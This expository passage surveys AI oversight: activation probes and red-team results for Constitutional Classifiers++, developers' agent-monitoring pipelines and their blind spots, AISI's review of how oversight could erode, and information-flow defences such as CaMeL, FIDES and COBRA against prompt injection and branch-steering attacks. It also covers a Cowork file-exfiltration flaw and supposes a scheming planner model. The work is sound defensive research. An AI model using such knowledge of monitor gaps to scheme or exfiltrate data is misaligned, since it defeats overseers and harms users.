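A gate can look inside the model it guards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a gate at Anthropic to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, which reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

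*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe computes this score throughout the exchange and smooths it over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word does not block a harmless answer.

A probe partly avoids the trade-off between trust and ability. It is too simple to have aims or make plans, but it can use the large model's representation of the text. It also adds very little computation, because the large model produces the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

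In the full system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests to be refused.

Red-teamers then made 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The new system is probably stronger, but one weakness is too few for a precise comparison. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The count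 also depends partly on how language models graded the answers.

The probe's errors were more independent of a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors were of each other, even though all of them learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is surprising if lineage is the main concern, because the probe reads the gated model's own activations. As with Yang's list of text patterns, a gate that works differently seems to add more than another gate of the same kind. However, both classifiers came from Anthropic models, so the study did not compare the probe with a classifier from another developer.

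These tests involved people trying to misuse a model, so they do not show how well a probe would detect a scheming model. Developers have thousands of examples of misuse from red-teaming but few confirmed cases of scheming. A probe trained on artificial cases of scheming might miss real ones that look different in the activations.

Anthropic still wants to read internal activity because more of a model's thinking may now happen outside its written reasoning (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough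 to be a primary line of defence.

### How developers monitor their own agents

Monitors built from a developer's own models are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. If each stage receives only what the previous one passes on, the stronger models will never examine anything the probes miss. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and audits current traffic, which could reveal such misses.

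Neither company relies on monitoring alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes that contain models during research, and Anthropic's Risk Report lists sandboxes and blocking classifiers for internal use. These limits still apply when a monitor fails. Someone must also have the authority to act on an alert. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes that the public record names a role that can approve a model's temporary use before an audit is finished, but no role that can withdraw that approval.

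Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for further break-ins by the company's models. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 53%, and Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models.

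The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how long such methods will keep working. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), five AISI researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. They identified more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. According to AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, current techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that future systems may not have.

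Taylor and the other researchers consider an agent's written reasoning the most informative evidence monitors currently have. It probably helps weaker monitors most, because recognising a written plan takes less ability than inferring one from a series of commands. If agents stop writing out their plans, the gap between weak and strong monitors is likely to widen. Monitoring actions alone would still provide minimal oversight where the actions themselves make the harm obvious, but the researchers do not consider that sufficient. They regard methods that read internal activity as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

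The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, along with control measures such as blocking or rolling back suspicious outputs, will be enough to prevent harm. If it is enough, a developer can deploy an agent without being sure of its aims. Otherwise, the developer needs stronger evidence before deployment that the agent is aligned, and needs the same evidence for a monitor built from the same model.

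The evidence on both sides is still limited. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. Developers also do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so UK AISI warns that some oversight could disappear unnoticed.

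## Which decisions can be taken away from models altogether?

An agent without a network connection cannot upload a file, even if its monitor fails. Ordinary code can enforce a limit like this without judging what the agent intends or what the user wanted.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but change only those in its working folder, and it blocks network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that they also cover any program that a command starts. Inside the sandbox, a command such as "make clean" therefore cannot delete anything outside the folder.

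Developers can limit an agent's credentials in a similar way. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the machine, so code running in it cannot leak them. The machine instead receives a token with limited powers that works for one session.

These limits can still be too loose. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed all traffic to them. Anthropic learned from an outside report that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter checked which server the data was going to, but not which account would receive it. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that a sandbox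 with any outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. Many useful agents need both private data and outgoing access, so a safe design also needs rules about which data may go where.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, labels data by origin and restricts where it may go. A label usually records whether an outsider could have influenced the data (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result.

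Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some e-mails. One, from Priya, contains unreleased sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Priya's e-mail is readable by Alex and Priya, and Marco's by Alex and Marco. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes is labelled as readable only by Alex:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

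The code therefore won't let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into the original e-mail, the agent could send the reply without asking.

### How CaMeL sends a report

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses such labels and strictly divides the work between two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with a request much like "Send Bob the quarterly report. His address is in his last e-mail."

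1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Bob's last e-mail, extracts the address, fetches the report and sends it. This model never sees the e-mail or the report.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and labels it as untrusted.
3. The program passes the e-mail to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in the form of an e-mail address. The interpreter records that the address came from the e-mail, so the address is untrusted too.
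4. The interpreter fetches the report and records who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for the e-mail tool. The policy is a small function that examines the recipient, the attachment and their labels, then allows or denies the call. In this case it requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter stops and can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker has planted text in the e-mail telling the agent to forward the user's whole inbox. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return an address, and the program has no step that forwards an inbox. The attacker can still change the address, but CaMeL's last step prevents the report from going to the attacker. Willison had proposed the same division between two models in 2023, but his design didn't track where values came from, so it would have sent the report to the attacker's address.

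The interpreter would also have stopped Bob's real address, because it came from the same e-mail and the interpreter cannot distinguish a genuine address from a forged one. If the user had typed the address or the policy had listed it as a known contact, the report could have gone out without confirmation. The policy can also check whether Bob is allowed to read the report.

### How FIDES differs

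*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets its planner choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. The planner sees trusted results directly, while code replaces each untrusted result with a variable name. The planner can pass that name to a tool or to a quarantined model without reading the result itself.

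FIDES can require that only trusted information determine whether a message is sent and to whom, while allowing untrusted material in the text. An agent can then send a summary of a web page to a colleague the user named. In the report example, the address would still fail the check.

If the planner opens a variable to read its contents, its later decisions count as untrusted, and the code blocks sensitive tools. This is awkward when the next step depends on an e-mail, for example if the user wants a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. A policy may accept that answer because an attacker who controls it can choose only between two outcomes. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their main tests.

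### What exactly is guaranteed

CaMeL's design offers two guarantees. Every action the agent takes belongs to a plan based only on trusted information (control-flow integrity), and every tool call that runs complies with that tool's policy. Both guarantees hold no matter how badly the quarantined model is fooled, provided that the labels are right, the interpreter has no faults and, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, every action goes through the interpreter.

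Neither guarantee requires the two models to make different mistakes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with the same model in both roles. The protection comes from what each copy can read and do, so using the same model twice does not weaken it.

The interpreter's correctness is harder to establish than it looks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports leaks in CaMeL's tracking. For example, when a secret determines whether the program changes a value, an unchanged value can also reveal the secret, but CaMeL adds a label only if the value changes. The paper also presents an alternative whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof that, roughly, secrets cannot affect public results except through declared exceptions or through whether the program finishes. FIDES has a weaker guarantee, which covers secrets that flow directly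 into a tool call but not what an observer could infer from the order of the calls.

Even a perfect interpreter leaves several kinds of harm open:

- An untrusted e-mail can make a summary false or empty, and the agent may send that summary to the right person.
- An attacker can supply false information that steers a program into one of its planned branches.
- The user's request may itself be harmful, for instance because someone tricked the user into pasting it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt among the design's gaps.
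- The privileged model may misread an honest request. If the user asks it to "clean up the repo" and it plans a force-push, every value involved may be trusted, and a policy based only on origin would let the command run.

Labels therefore do little about the overeager behaviour that auto mode's classifier most often misses. They also don't make the privileged model honest. If that model were scheming, it could write a harmful plan in response to a harmless request, and only the policies would limit the damage.

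### Agents that talk to each other or use a screen

Combining two safe systems can make them unsafe. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied groups in which one CaMeL agent gives tasks to others. If the first agent includes text from an untrusted source in its instructions, the second treats that text as its user's request, and the label is lost. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacks, the attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

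Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because the privileged model has to plan for pages it cannot see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote plans with an average of about 40 branches, compared with about four for ordinary office tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, and attackers had more branches to choose from.

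Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that attacks meant to steer an agent into a harmful branch succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with separate planning and reading models. Their system, COBRA, also fixes in advance which sites each branch may contact and which values it may send. If no trusted source can supply an important value, COBRA asks the user. It stopped all 199 test attacks and wrongly blocked four of 138 harmless cases. It kept 97% of the two-model agent's success on harmless tasks, but that agent is already less capable than an unprotected one.

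### The price in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work while attackers plant instructions in the data. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
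| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's average success across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss, reaching 50%. Travel was the exception, because the policies allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted information. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's success on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

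In return, the checks stopped every real attack, while 152 had succeeded against the unprotected ordinary agent. But Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data would not have a list of the fields that attacks will use.

CaMeL's policy checks also reduce the number of tasks it completes. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, it completed 67% to 71% of them without the checks, depending on the model, and 37.5% with them. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few tasks and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system. Another group found a similar drop on Slack tasks with a different system, from 15 of 21 tasks completed to 8.

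Peters-Gill and colleagues found that separating the models, even without policies, lowered success on a set of industrial tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better planners seem to lose less when they can't see the data, but even their loss is large enough to matter.

### Where judgement comes back

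Willison is uneasy about asking users to write policies, and some newer systems give part of that job to a model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, checks a whole plan before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. A model can translate a user's written requirements into formal logic for this check. In COBRA, a model decides what each branch may do. These models read only trusted material, so an attacker cannot influence them through a web page, but the code will enforce any mistake they make.

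Someone also has to assign the labels. GitHub, working with Microsoft, labels files from public code repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. That is a sensible default, but an employee may have copied a stranger's text into a private repository. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the company's version of FIDES treats the output of any tool the developer forgot to label as trusted and public. A forgotten label therefore lets data through, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing by default.

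Extracting a value is usually left to a model as well. If Bob's e-mail contains three addresses, the quarantined model chooses one. The interpreter can verify that the address came from the e-mail, but not that it is the one Bob meant.

When a rule allows exceptions, a person or a model again has to make the hardest decisions. Garby and colleagues let their planning model declare, before it sees any outside data, that the program may treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. With one model, this raised the success rate on the banking tasks from 62.5% to 75%. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. A rule based on where data comes from cannot distinguish the real bill from the false one in this case, because the user has told the agent to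 trust the file. A second record of the payment could help to tell them apart, as in Zanolini's study.

### Are fixed rules too coarse?

Critics can point out that much of this burden falls on honest work. The interpreter blocks both Bob's real address and a forged one, and Microsoft acknowledges that a single untrusted document can make the rest of an agent's run untrusted. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that many of these methods slow agents down, and calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe.

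The benefit can also look small. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, CaMeL without policy checks stopped all but five of 622 attacks. Turning the checks on stopped the other five but nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

However, these were fixed attacks, and a real attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that, on another benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Repeated attempts don't make a correct rule about recipients more likely to fail. The rule is probably worth its drawbacks where one success would be disastrous, as with a bank transfer, and much less so where the worst outcome is a poor summary.

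According to the friction argument, people who meet too many refusals will switch the protection off. Claude Code's users have done this with permission prompts, but the studies of CaMeL and FIDES used benchmarks instead of real users, so they can't show whether label checks would have the same effect. Fixed limits can also reduce friction. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do little damage.

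Real use may soon provide better evidence. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026, and GitHub's command-line coding agent also has a version. Both are experimental and off by default. When an action would break a rule, the software can ask a person to approve it. Microsoft wants these requests to be rare and to show where the untrusted data came from. A user who sees that Bob's address came from an e-mail has more reason to check it than one who is only asked to approve a message, but may still approve it without looking.
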